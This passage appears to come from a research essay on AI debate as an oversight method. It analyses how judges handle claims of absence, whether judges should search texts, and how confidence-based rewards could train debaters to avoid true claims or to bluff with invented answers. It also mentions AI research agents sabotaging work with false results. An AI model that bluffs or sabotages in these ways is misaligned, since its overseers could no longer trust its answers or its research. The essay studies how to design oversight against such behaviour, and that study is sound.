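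Changing the balance between quotation and argument may matter more than changing their total amount. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was much more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. The arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. But in a debate without arguments, the honest debater could not defend a claim of absence, because they could not even state it.

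Larger limits have two drawbacks. AI judges tend to prefer longer arguments, even weaker ones, so debaters with more space can gain by padding. Bowman (2023) also points out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that a judge who has seen enough of the story can ignore the debaters, so the experiment no longer tests debate.

### Searching the text

A judge who can search the text can check some claims of absence without an opposing debater. The software that verifies quotations already checks whether a string of words appears in the text, and Kenton and colleagues gave such a tool to judges as well as debaters. The same check on a single word could confirm that "bounty" never occurs in a story. In the consultancy about *The Desert and the Stars*, the judge had to trust a consultant who said that only one line mentioned farms. A search for "farm" would have listed every line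 containing the word.

A search can show that a word is absent, but the claim is usually that an idea is absent. If the story described a woman planting her own fields, she could be a farmer even if the word "farmer" never appeared. In the debate about *Stalemate in Space*, one debater noted that the shooting scene uses no names, so a search for "Kane", the man who is shot, would miss it. Claims about what a text implies are even harder to check by searching, because the relevant passage may share no words with the claim.

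The debaters could make searches more useful by proposing the terms. The debater who claims that the story never explains Harrow's departure might list "navy", "discharge" and "court martial", and the opponent could add "the service". The software would then show the judge every match. Suppose that the search would find an existing passage 60% of the time, and the opponent would produce it 70% of the time. If both find nothing, a judge who started at even odds should be 89% sure that the passage is absent, compared with 77% from the opponent's silence alone. This assumes that the two fail independently, but a debater may also miss unusual wording that the search misses, so the real gain would be smaller.

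A language model could search for ideas instead of words, but if it found no match, the judge would have to trust that result, which is itself a claim of absence by an AI system.

Letting the judge search also shows them more of the story, which narrows the knowledge gap the experiments are meant to create. Bowman argues that keyword search is not enough to answer QuALITY questions, but the hurried readers who failed those questions had no debaters to tell them what to search for.

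No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have let a judge search a hidden text. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, judges could see the whole task, yet in two of the five pairings of debater and judge models, the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. These judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize. A judge with a search tool might neglect it in the same way.

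### Leaving a debate unresolved

In his talk, Bowman instead accepts that many debates will not resolve, but wants the judge to be right whenever one does. He thinks a judge should stay at 50%, even if one debater has argued much better, unless that debater has given fully satisfactory reasons. He was worried that after months of practice, judges in the human debates still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

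This policy is safer for someone who has to act on the answer, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were right more often when they were confident. But Bowman also says that a verdict should not depend on whether the debaters raised all the right objections in a particular debate. He expects a successful case to be close to a proof, with the judge checking every step. A true claim of absence cannot meet this standard, because it rests on an opponent's silence, and neither can many whole-text conclusions.

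### What unresolved debates teach the debaters

The drawback appears when developers train debaters on the verdicts. In Bowman's plan, the reward depends on the judge's confidence, so a judge who is 75% sure of an answer gives its debater a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. Suppose the reward is the judge's probability for the debater's answer minus one half. The table gives the average reward for a debater who makes a claim of absence, first with a judge who demands positive proof and then with one who reports the confidence that an opponent's silence justifies. Both judges start from even odds.

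| Chance that the opponent would produce an existing passage | True claim, judge demands proof | False claim, judge demands proof | True claim, judge counts silence | False claim, judge counts silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.35 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.45 | +0.41 | −0.41 |

If the judge demands proof, debaters can be penalized for false claims of absence but never rewarded for true ones. They still learn to refute false claims, but since even an honest debater may misread the story and be penalized, the safest strategy is to avoid making claims of absence.

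This matters more if debaters choose their own answers, as Michael and colleagues envisage for future training. Suppose the true answer is that the story never explains Harrow's departure, but a suggestive line about a quarrel could support an invented reason. Say the judge gives the invented reason a probability of 90% in 20% of debates, 10% in another 10%, and 50% in the rest. The true answer scores zero and the invented one scores 0.04 on average, so training would favor the invention.

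The choice of reward can reverse this. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for debaters, an unresolved debate scores −1 and the invented reason averages −1.06. To be worth the risk, the invented reason would have to succeed about 2.7 times as often as it was exposed. A logarithmic reward discourages bluffing, but it still gives a debater no reason to defend the true answer well.

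Whole-text conclusions can do worse. In the earlier example of ten weak hints, a judge who saw five passages from each side ended up giving the correct answer a 32% probability. The honest debater would then be penalized 0.18 for a good argument that did not fit.

Some of the answers developers most want from AI systems are claims of absence. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, and one of the argument's four main claims is that good performance in debate implies that the system is mostly honest. "This research contains no sabotage" is a claim of absence. If debates rarely reward such claims, a system could perform well in them without learning to make those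 claims honestly.

Bowman's plan uses the judge's confidence both to reward debaters and to decide which answers users can act on. Developers could separate these uses. Training could reward debaters according to the judge's best estimate, which would count an opponent's failure to quote a refuting passage as evidence if the opponent was guaranteed a reply. Users could act only on answers whose probability is above a high threshold. This would restore some reward for defending true claims of absence, but the reward would be only as accurate as the judge's estimate of how often opponents find a refuting passage when one exists. Developers could measure that rate by planting a refuting passage in some texts and counting how often the opponent quotes it.
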